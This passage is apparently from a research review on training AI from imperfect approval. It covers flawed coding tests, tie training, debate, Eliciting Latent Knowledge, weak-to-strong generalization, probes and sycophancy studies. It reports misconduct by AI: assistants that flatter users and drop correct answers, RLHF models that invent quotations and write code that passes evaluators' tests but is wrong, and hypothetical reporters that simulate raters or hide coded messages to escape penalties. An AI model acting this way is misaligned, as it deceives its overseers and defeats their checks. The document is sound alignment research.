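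The makers of such collections usually check that the original repair passes the tests and the unrepaired code fails them. This doesn't show that every correct repair passes. To find out, Zhang and colleagues had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compare each condition in the tests with the issue. Whenever either model suspected that a condition was unfair, both wrote a repair that followed the issue but differed from the original on that point. Zhang and colleagues counted an error only if the tests rejected a repair that the models judged to be a reasonable reading of the issue.

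Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had tests that reject correct repairs. About half of these errors came from tests that required behaviour the issue never called for. Others came from tests that required exact wording, or a function name that the issue didn't give. One issue called for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but the hidden test required the original author's exact sentence. A model added a warning in all eight of its attempts at this task. Two attempts reproduced the sentence and earned the reward, while four failed on the wording alone.

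These errors are systematic because the label depends on whether an attempt does what the original author did, rather than whether it solves the problem. They are also more common in tasks the model never solves, which developers might mistake for hard tasks. In a training set of 512 tasks, 74% of those that the untrained model never solved in eight attempts had this flaw, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast (61% against 21%) using labels that human annotators had made for another project. When they repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to the issue, the model solved it 2.1 more times out of eight on average, and one task went from zero successes to seven after they added a single sentence.

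A filter that drops the tasks a model never solves does not remove the harmful errors, which are in tasks that the model sometimes solves. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns only when their rewards differ. A task that always gives zero therefore teaches it almost nothing, whether or not the zeros are correct. In the tasks that the model sometimes solves, flawed tests supplied about a fifth of the comparisons it could learn from, and a filter based on success rates keeps those tasks.

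Zhang and colleagues trained a model with nine billion weights on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of matched difficulty. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher than training on the original tasks on two sets of unseen problems. Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. The differences are small and come from three training runs per set, but they are consistent with the idea that better labels matter.

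The tests also pass wrong repairs. Among 1,854 different repairs that passed, 26.1% were demonstrably wrong because they broke something that had worked before, and the two AI models did not agree that another 37.3% were correct. New tests caught about a quarter of the wrong repairs in a sample from training, but adding those tests had no detectable effect on what the model learned.

Running code exposes repairs that look right but crash, which a person reading them might approve. It misses errors on inputs that no test tries, and it creates a new disagreement between approval and goodness by rejecting good work. The audit found many of these rejections because people can run and inspect a rejected repair. But deciding whether the repair is a reasonable reading of the issue still takes judgment, which AI models supplied here. Two team members checked 45 suspected conditions without knowing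 the verdicts, and both agreed with the verdict on 33. Human screening has also done poorly here. People had screened SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test collection, to remove unfair tests, but OpenAI later found such tests in most of the tasks that models often failed.

A program that checks formal mathematical proofs is much more reliable than a test suite, since it covers every case the theorem covers. But someone still has to judge whether the theorem, as written in the program's language, is the claim people care about.

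### Pairs of equally good answers

Even with perfect labels, a model can learn to give some weight to appearances. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) studied what a model learns from such pairs when quality is correlated with an irrelevant feature.

Suppose the model scores an answer by its quality and its appearance, and training changes the weight on each by w_q and w_a. For each pair, let Δq be how much better the winner is and Δa how much better it looks. Angle brackets stand for the average over all pairs, and β for how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Under an approximation that assumes small differences in score, training settles where

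⟨Δq²⟩ · w_q + ⟨Δq·Δa⟩ · w_a = (2/β) · ⟨Δq⟩

⟨Δq·Δa⟩ · w_q + ⟨Δa²⟩ · w_a = (2/β) · ⟨Δa⟩

Suppose the better answer wins every comparison, leading by 1 point of quality in half the pairs and by 3 points in the other half. It also leads by exactly 1 point of appearance in every pair. The averages on the left are then 5, 2 and 1, and those on the right are 2 and 1. The solution is w_q = 0 and w_a = 2/β, so all the weight goes to appearance, although every label is correct. Training of this kind favors weights that give the winner about the same lead in every pair, and appearance does this better than quality because its lead never varies. More data of the same kind would not change the result, since the equations contain only averages.

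The remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in appearance, and to pick the "winner" of each at random. Any preference between the two then raises the model's average loss. If the model scores one answer 1 point higher, its loss is 0.31 when the random label agrees and 1.31 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.81. With no preference, the loss is 0.69 either way. Because the two answers are equally good, favoring quality doesn't add to the loss on these pairs.

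In the invented case, suppose that half of all pairs are now ties whose answers differ by 1 point in appearance. The weights become one third of 2/β for quality and one sixth for appearance. (The example stretches the approximation, so the exact figures mean little.)

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a language model with about a billion weights, which had to choose between two hotels. Price, location and rating determined which hotel was better. Lobby size and number of employees didn't matter, but in training they correlated almost perfectly with quality.

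| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in irrelevant features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot in irrelevant features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

They also trained a small network. With ordinary pairs, its accuracy under reversed correlations stayed around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, accuracy rose to about 70%. Both experiments used artificial data, in which the team knew exactly what quality was.

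Training on ties reduces a feature's influence only if the tied options differ in that feature, but developers don't have to know what the feature is. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the team, presents this as a major advantage, since a model could be tracking more irrelevant features than anyone can list. A varied collection of ties would weaken many of them at once. Still, knowing the features helps in choosing ties. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) worked out how much each tie would reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant features, but the calculation requires knowing those features. They instead pick the ties where the model has the strongest preference, because it learns nothing from a tie where it is already indifferent. This gave results comparable to choosing ties at random, but with fewer ties.

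Developers do have to know that the two answers are equally good. A reader of the post asked how they could know this when they have only human judgment. The reader imagined a quick judgment that matches real quality fairly well and a careful one that matches it better, with much the same errors in both. The author agreed that using careful judgment to choose the ties reduces the influence of quick judgment but can't make training more accurate than the careful judgment itself.

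A bad tie can even do harm. If two answers look equal to the most careful judge but one is really better, random labels train the model to ignore the difference in the cases where developers would most want it to detect one. Near-ties with small, unsystematic errors do much less harm, and the hotel experiment used near-ties throughout. According to the post, the method addresses models that learn the wrong thing from good labels and doesn't correct bad labels. Finding enough ties for large models is still an open problem.

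### Raters with AI assistance

Better judgments are therefore worth having even for training on ties, and AI systems might help people make them. In the simplest arrangement, a critic points out flaws in an answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, so each can expose the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer unopposed.

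*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not (2026)* found that debate significantly improved human judges' accuracy and corrected far more beliefs than it reversed. The benefit also appeared to carry over to related subtopics. Consultancy, which has no opponent, made people more confident but not more accurate, so a persuasive assistant is not enough, and much of debate's benefit seems to come from the opponent.

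When weaker AI models did the judging, some improved and others got worse. In panels made up of copies of the same model, wrong positions seemed at least as persuasive as right ones. These results matter because human judges are too slow and expensive to label everything, and developers will want to replace them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of using debate to get reward labels from a weaker judge, but it studies answers that the judge can see and try to refute, not facts hidden from the judge. It also cites 2025 research that compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four methods succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

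Some theorists try to prove that a debate will reach the right answer. In these proofs, the debaters usually reduce a large question to small ones that the judge can answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents such a protocol and proves that nobody can improve on it without assuming more about the structure of human judgments. People still provide the final check, so if they share a misconception about one of the small questions, a debater can steer the argument towards it.

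Christiano and colleagues grant that all of this works. In the next step of their series, AI assistants, perhaps trained by debate, do honest science for people and explain the results. With this help, an operator can plant much subtler errors in the SmartVault, including ones that depend on discoveries no unaided person would understand. A reporter that uses only the original human concepts gets those cases wrong.

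Their counterexample concerns how much computing is needed. The vault's AI learned about the world by gradient descent, which only has to make its predictions good, whereas science has to find explanations that people can follow. The two may not discover the same things with the same amount of computing. Christiano and colleagues compare a system that predicts how a protein folds with one that can also explain why, and think the second may well take far more computing to train. They want a solution that needs only a little more computing than the original AI. The new rival is therefore a reporter that gives the best answer people could reach with as much AI assistance as that limit allows. As far as the developers and their assistants can tell, it is right in every training case.

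Christiano and colleagues also ask whether people could adopt the knowledge that gradient descent finds. In a proposal called imitative generalization, developers would search for changes to the human picture of the world that would let people, with AI help, make the best predictions. This might close the gap between what people learn through science and what gradient descent finds, but the best predictions may come from a picture with no "diamond" or "robber" in it. People would then have to work out which parts of the new picture correspond to those concepts. Christiano and colleagues think that people might recognise the right match once they saw it, but can't say how people would do so for every possible picture. If developers train a reporter on whatever labels people can give, it could again learn to simulate those people.

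"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" then turns from richer data to training methods that prefer the direct translator. It still requires a method to work in the worst case. But a real AI may well think in terms of diamonds and robbers, and its advantage over well-assisted people may be small for a long time.

### Errors that data can expose

Suppose developers do everything they can, including hiring experts, waiting for outcomes, planting errors, running tests and holding debates. Let B* be their final judgment, and suppose they use it to label the network's training data.

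Wherever User2's beliefs differ from B*, a label can now expose the error and count against "looks like a strawberry to User2". Enough of these labels will rule out that candidate. The correlation between User2's approval and goodness had not yet been broken, but it could be. The shopping experiment broke a similar correlation just by letting buyers find out what they had bought.

But the labels now depend on the truth only through B*, just as they earlier depended on it only through User2's belief. "Good" and "good according to B*" therefore form an inseparable pair until somebody improves on B*. A new instrument or scientific result may do that, and people can then correct old labels. Until then, developers can't measure how often B* is wrong by collecting more labels from it, and they would already know how to correct any particular error they could name.

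## Which concept does a network adopt when the data cannot decide?

The labels may fit "good" and "good according to B*" equally well, but training produces one network, which will eventually encounter a case where the two differ. Its behaviour then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The maze agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line had such a bias, since its rewards had never favoured colour over shape.

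A small calculation shows how gradient descent can produce a preference without any difference in loss. Suppose a network already represents both the truth and the rater's belief, and training only has to set how much each of them counts. Let t and b be the truth and the belief about a case, each +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Let s_t and s_b be how strongly they register in the network's internal activity. The output is

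output = w_t · s_t · t + w_b · s_b · b

and both weights, w_t and w_b, start at zero. In training, t and b always agree, so every step changes the two weights in proportion to s_t and s_b. The two terms of the output therefore stay in the ratio s_t² to s_b². If the belief registers twice as strongly as the truth, it gets four fifths of the influence, and the output follows the belief whenever the two disagree. More training examples of the same kind leave the ratio as it is.

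Real networks also change what they represent as they learn, so the calculation covers only a simple case. But it shows why people on both sides argue about which concept is simpler, or easier for a network to learn.

### Is the truth simpler than the rater?

In the SmartVault, there is a decent argument that honest reporting is simpler. The direct translator only has to specify where the predictor keeps each human concept. The human simulator has to specify a person's whole picture of the world, plus a way of reasoning with it. Christiano and colleagues try to exploit such differences by adding a penalty to the reporter's training:

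total = loss on the training questions + penalty on the reporter

If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues consider five penalties and, for each one, look for a case where it fails.

A penalty on complexity favors the translator only while translation is simple. The human simulator has a fixed size, because it depends on the human's picture of the world, but the translator may need to grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, a rule that turns its conclusions into "two people are in the room" could eventually become longer than a description of a human. This comparison somewhat favors the human simulator, though, because the version that better data fails to rule out imitates people with as much AI help as the computing budget allows, and that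 budget also grows with the predictor.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about a penalty on computing time. The predictor has already worked out what happens in the vault, so the translator can look the answer up, while the simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the video. The penalty favors the translator only if the training questions require hard reasoning from the simulator. Hard questions that neither reporter can answer, such as what an encrypted message says, don't help. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

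Another penalty falls on reporters that rely on later steps of the predictor's computation. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer "the diamond is gone" once the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator needs a later step, which computes whether the screen will rip, because the person's belief depends on it. The penalty fails when a thief tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. At the moment of tampering, the theft is still uncertain, but it is already certain that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either "the diamond is safe" or "people will think so" therefore finishes earlier than an honest one.

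The translator is also like a dictionary for one particular predictor, and outputs gibberish with any other. The simulator works with many predictors because it needs only the predicted video, which suggests penalising reporters that do the same. But a bad reporter could test whether it is connected to the expected predictor and output nonsense otherwise. This test is simple to add when the predictor is easy to describe, such as a simulation of a vast number of atoms under a few simple laws.

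The last penalty is for inconsistency. If two break-ins are nearly identical but only one is visible on camera, a reporter that describes tampering only in the visible one looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply, though they say their argument for this is far from conclusive.

They ended up fairly optimistic. Several of the penalties seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was any fundamental difficulty. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

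In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to submit better proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and a counterexample to each main family of ideas.

| Proposal | Why it should hurt the human simulator | How a bad reporter could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | It gives the same answer in any two worlds that look the same on video | It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the video |
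| Penalise reporters that help to predict what people believe | It contains a model of a person | It contains the same model in scrambled form, which nothing else can use |
| Reward answers that help a second AI do some task | Its answers leave out what the video doesn't show | It passes coded messages in claims that nobody can check, such as events on the far side of the moon |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | Its answer flips once a screen goes up too fast for the camera to catch | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where a small change like adding "not" reverses the meaning, so honest answers jump too |
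| Train reporters for a series of ever stronger predictors, starting with one that is easy to translate | Staying honest takes only a small change each time | The predictor develops a completely new way of predicting, which needs a new translation |

The final row is relevant beyond the SmartVault. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine learning researchers hope a system that learns honesty early in training will stay honest, because switching to dishonesty would be a bigger change.

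Most of these escapes assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, but some need further assumptions. The centre thought that the coded messages, if they were to survive simple countermeasures, required another pessimistic assumption about the world, and it gave prizes to proposals that would fail only under such an assumption. A counterexample of this kind shows that a penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail in a network somebody actually trains. Evidence on whether it would fail there has to come from studying what training does.

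### Shortcuts come first in a small network

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a result about a two-layer network that learns from lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is positive exactly when the first two numbers differ (the XOR rule), and neither number alone gives any hint of the label. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples.

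The network learns the shortcut first, and its reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially. When the shortcut is almost always right, this reliance then hinders learning of the real rule, XOR. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on examples where it fails. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

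Here the data do favour the correct rule, because a few examples contradict the shortcut. The proof that the shortcut stays dominant requires the share of those examples to shrink towards zero as d grows. When the share is constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of units. That fits the CoinRun result, where moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change the agent's behaviour considerably.

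The tendency to learn the shortcut could favour truth or work against it, depending on which concept is the shortcut. In the proof, the network starts from random weights and learns the shortcut because it takes one number, while the correct rule takes a combination of two. But a language model has already learned a great deal before anyone rates its answers. If it represents "true" more directly than "what a rater would believe", the same tendency would favour the truth.

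### Do strong models copy a weak supervisor's errors?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by letting a small language model stand in for the human rater. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The measure of success is the share of the gap that the large model recovers:

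share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied all of its supervisor's labels would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches when trained on correct labels. With an extra loss term that encourages confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. GPT-4 had evidently learned something closer to the task itself than to its supervisor's version of it. Burns and colleagues suggest this happens because a strong model already has good representations of the task, so the weak labels only have to bring them out.

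The results were much worse on reward modelling, where the model learns which chatbot answers people prefer. This is the task most like learning from approval. No method worked consistently across all the tasks.

Later research suggests why a student model sometimes doesn't adopt its teacher's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can learn from a teacher with 70% accuracy and reach 75%. It explores complementary knowledge as the explanation, since each model may know things the other doesn't. If this is right, the student should gain little when the two share the same misconceptions.

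The theory is less encouraging when errors all lean one way. According to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), brief training on biased weak labels does not give a consistent estimate, meaning one that approaches the right answer as the data grow. Mixing in other data doesn't generally help if those data are biased too. The paper proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties, but describes it as impractical.

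Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the strong model often did worse than its weak supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the strong model. It beat the alternatives by over 30% on the shifted tasks and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. RAVEN needs supervisors that differ in accuracy, so it does little to correct a mistake they all make.

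The most important difference between this experiment and human supervision of future models, which Burns and colleagues point out, is that copying the supervisor could become much easier. A large model may have no ready-made concept of "what a small model would say here", which makes a small supervisor hard to copy, but future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. In that case, s_b would be large in the calculation at the start of this section. GPT-4 also learned from text by people who could do these tasks, so the right answers were already familiar to it. Knowledge that no human has might be harder to bring out.

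### Probes on models that give wrong answers

The "quirky" models are closer to the case of a rater whose mistakes are easy to predict. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 fine-tuned models. The labels were correct when the prompt named "Alice" and followed a simple false rule when it named "Bob". In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he judges "37 + 45 = 92" true.

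The team then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's examples. There, the correct answer always matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn either. Only Bob's examples show which one it learned, and on those the best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. Probes on later layers were less predictable than those on the middle layers.

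A harder test trained probes on only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles a situation people hope for, in which they check the easy cases and rely on a probe for the rest. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Bob's own labels averaged 0.53, and one trained on Alice's labels for hard questions averaged 0.87. The best probe trained on easy questions recovered 75% of that gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.79.

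When the probes' training data did not distinguish the truth from the model's output, the probes usually tracked the truth. This is good evidence that the more convenient concept can be the right one. But the probes learned from correct labels, whereas a rater with a misconception would mislabel some of the easy questions too.

High accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a probe has found the concept its makers intended. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this with an image network and 148 concepts. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe to detect pictures without horses that the first had mistaken for horse pictures, so its training data contained no horses. Across all the concepts, probes trained this second way detected the actual concept with 74% accuracy, compared with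 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also pointed in similar directions inside the network, which suggests that ordinary probes depend heavily on things that often appear with the concept.

### Searching for truth without labels

If labels pull a network towards the rater, one could try to find the truth without any. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe p gives each text a probability of being true, and training lowers

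[ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + min( p(yes), p(no) )²

summed over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Truth shares this structure with every yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the word "banana". If p(yes) is 1 when the word appears and 0 when it doesn't, and p(no) is the reverse, both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every such property fits the method's loss perfectly. The proof shows only that these probes can exist, and which one training finds depends on inductive bias.

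One experiment tested whether unsupervised methods could tell positive film reviews from negative ones when either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, for CCS and two simpler methods. The simpler methods had learned to detect the added word, and so had many of the CCS probes, which differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting points.

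In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's real sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent, and they expect later methods to also have difficulty telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

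Later methods use more of what a model has learned. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a pretrained model labels a set of questions, and the procedure removes contradictions between the labels. It then divides the questions into groups, trains the model on all but one group, relabels the remaining group with the trained model, and repeats. This pushes the labels towards a set in which each is easy to predict from the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that such methods have matched training on correct labels, and explains them in terms of description length, as a search for the set of labels that takes the fewest bits to describe to someone who already has the pretrained model.

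This approach deliberately uses inductive bias. It should work where the truth is, for the model, the most coherent account of the questions. But for a model trained on vast amounts of human writing, a popular belief might be just as coherent.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, ran harder tests of the current methods. Their main example used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They gave one solution in each pair, chosen at random, an extra feature unrelated to its correctness.

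| Feature added to one solution | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with it | more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation marks | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | within 2 points |

More prominent features did more harm, and somebody's opinion did the most. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. With one exception, the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. Probes trained with labels on an easier task had the same problem. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several probes, and mixing labelled easy cases with unlabelled hard ones. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable.

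Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could pick out malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were all or nearly all safe. Most did badly. The encouraging exception was a probe on a model with 70 billion weights, which reached an AUROC of 0.87 even though its labelled training data dealt with the much simpler question of which of two numbers is larger. The same kind of probe reached only 0.67 on a model with 8 billion weights. Larger models may have a more general representation of truth, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

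Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so their results are about reading a network, not what it would learn to do. They also point out that failures could go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where nobody has correct labels to compare with.

A network would be most likely to copy the rater if its labels came from people who share a misconception and it represented both that misconception and the truth. None of these experiments combines the two conditions. Bob's errors are systematic and easy to describe, but the probes' labels come from Alice. Alice the film expert has opinions that a network can read directly from the text, but that experiment uses no labels. The weak supervisors do supply wrong labels, but a strong model may have no good way to predict their errors. An experiment with both conditions would need questions that people predictably get wrong and researchers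 can answer correctly, which is feasible for common misconceptions.

### Concepts that usually occur together

In the film reviews, Alice's opinion was random, but a rater's belief is usually correct and so is strongly correlated with the truth. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how correlated two concepts can be before methods fail to find each one. They generated 382,459 training sentences, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, using a program that could control how often two concepts occurred together. They then made positive sentiment and science topics occur together more and more often, and checked how well different methods could still find each concept inside two small language models.

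Probes trained with labels had steady accuracy up to a correlation of about 0.5. Beyond that they got worse, though they remained the most accurate method up to about 0.9. One unsupervised method, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns from the difference in the model's activity between paired sentences, had steady accuracy all the way to 1.0.

Even so, Mueller and colleagues accept the claim that no amount of data can separate concepts that always coincide. They say that separating such concepts requires a further assumption, which their method makes by relying on pairs in which only a few concepts change. They add that, in theory, a couple of examples where the concepts do not coincide are enough to separate them.

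The language models' weights stayed fixed throughout. The models had learned about sentiment and science from ordinary text, where the two are not tied together, and only the data for the probes and autoencoders were correlated. The study therefore supports the view that a network can contain separate concepts and that someone can find them even with biased labels. It doesn't show which concept the network would use if fine-tuned on the biased data.

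The probes here withstood a fairly strong correlation, while the horse probes picked up many things that occur with horses. The horse probes had only 100 training pictures each, and far more things accompany a horse in real photographs than accompany a cheerful tone in artificial sentences.

### Changing the training and keeping the labels

Developers can also influence which concept a network adopts without correcting any labels, for example by stating in the training prompt which behaviour the labels show. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model on examples of insecure code, which can make a model malicious in general. They included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt. When they tested the model without that instruction, it very rarely behaved maliciously.

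A likely explanation is that the prompt adds another candidate concept. "Be malicious" is one concept that accounts for the insecure code, but when the prompt is present, "do what the prompt says" accounts for it equally well. A model that already follows instructions has to change less to adopt the second concept than the first.

The malicious behaviour had not gone away, though. The prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back, "You write insecure code" brought it back to some degree, and even "You write secure code" had an effect. The training had tied the behaviour to a loosely defined type of prompt.

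*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) used a variant that draws one of three such prompts at random for each training example. With its settings, the method more strongly suppressed traits that occurred together with the requested one. This is useful when the other traits are also harmful. But if the same examples taught a model to flatter and to explain things patiently, suppressing the flattery might also make the model less patient.

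For human ratings, developers could write a training prompt that requests the answer a typical rater would believe, without needing a list of the raters' misconceptions. If the method worked as it did for insecure code, the network would associate the raters' view with that request and might still give its own best answer in other contexts. But the method may not work here, because with the political statements, most methods followed the more prominent feature regardless of the prompt.

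The other approach acts on the network's internal activity. Suppose a direction v in that activity, with length 1, represents the unwanted concept. Throughout fine-tuning, the developers replace the activity h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

which removes the part of h that lies along v. The network then can't lower its loss by relying on this direction, and training has to find some other way to fit the same labels. In the calculation at the start of this section, it amounts to setting s_b to zero, which leaves the truth with all the influence.

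Nadaf's result is the strongest for this approach, but blocking the "persona" component also kept the model from learning what the labels were meant to teach. Mueller and colleagues found that strengthening or weakening a feature that seemed to represent a single concept often changed several others, which may help explain such side effects.

To use this approach on ratings, developers would need a direction for "what the rater believes" that is separate from the direction for "true". They could look for it with questions they know the raters get wrong. If the network represents all of a rater's beliefs in the same way, a few such questions might be enough, and blocking the direction could also reduce the influence of misconceptions that nobody has noticed. If the network stores each misconception separately, blocking the known ones would leave the rest in place.

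## How do models trained on human approval behave when approval and quality conflict?

Chatbots trained on human ratings regularly face cases where the pleasing answer is wrong. Researchers call seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including Claude 2 and GPT-4.

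In one task, a user asked for comments on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. In another, the user said that an answer didn't seem right and asked whether the assistant was sure. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but apologised and named India after the user objected. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In a third task, a user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%. Llama 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most robust.

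The last task used 15 famous poems. In 300 prompts, the user credited a poem to the wrong poet and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the error without correcting it, even though all of them could name the right poet for every poem when asked.

### What the raters rewarded

Sharma and colleagues then examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features with 71% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion weights. (A reward model's predictions serve as the rewards in training.) No single feature changed the chance that raters chose an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects,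 but truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose an answer.

To test direct conflicts between the two, the team collected 266 misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that convincingly agreed. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Each agreeing answer was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, so this test was harsher than ordinary training.

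Human raters showed the same pattern. They didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, but they couldn't look anything up, and they chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Their errors were concentrated on certain questions, where a capable model could learn to expect them, as the argument about predictable mistakes requires.

Training on these preferences had mixed effects. Two forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. When the reward model was instead used to select the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two forms of sycophancy decreased. Training with a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but sycophancy remained after Claude 2's training.

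### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgment of a model's output. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators judged each model's output on 250 questions, before and after the model's RLHF training. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests.

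The story model had two versions, each trained with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for a problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

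| | Stories, specialised reward model | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The trained story models backed wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and their arguments were less often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. On one problem, its program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, though it failed the evaluator's first test.

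Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll dispute how much the story results show in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They report that the training code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's judgment, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models received no story at all. Training could therefore teach the model only to sound right about the story. Wen's team answered that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The critics reply that those judges had other aids.

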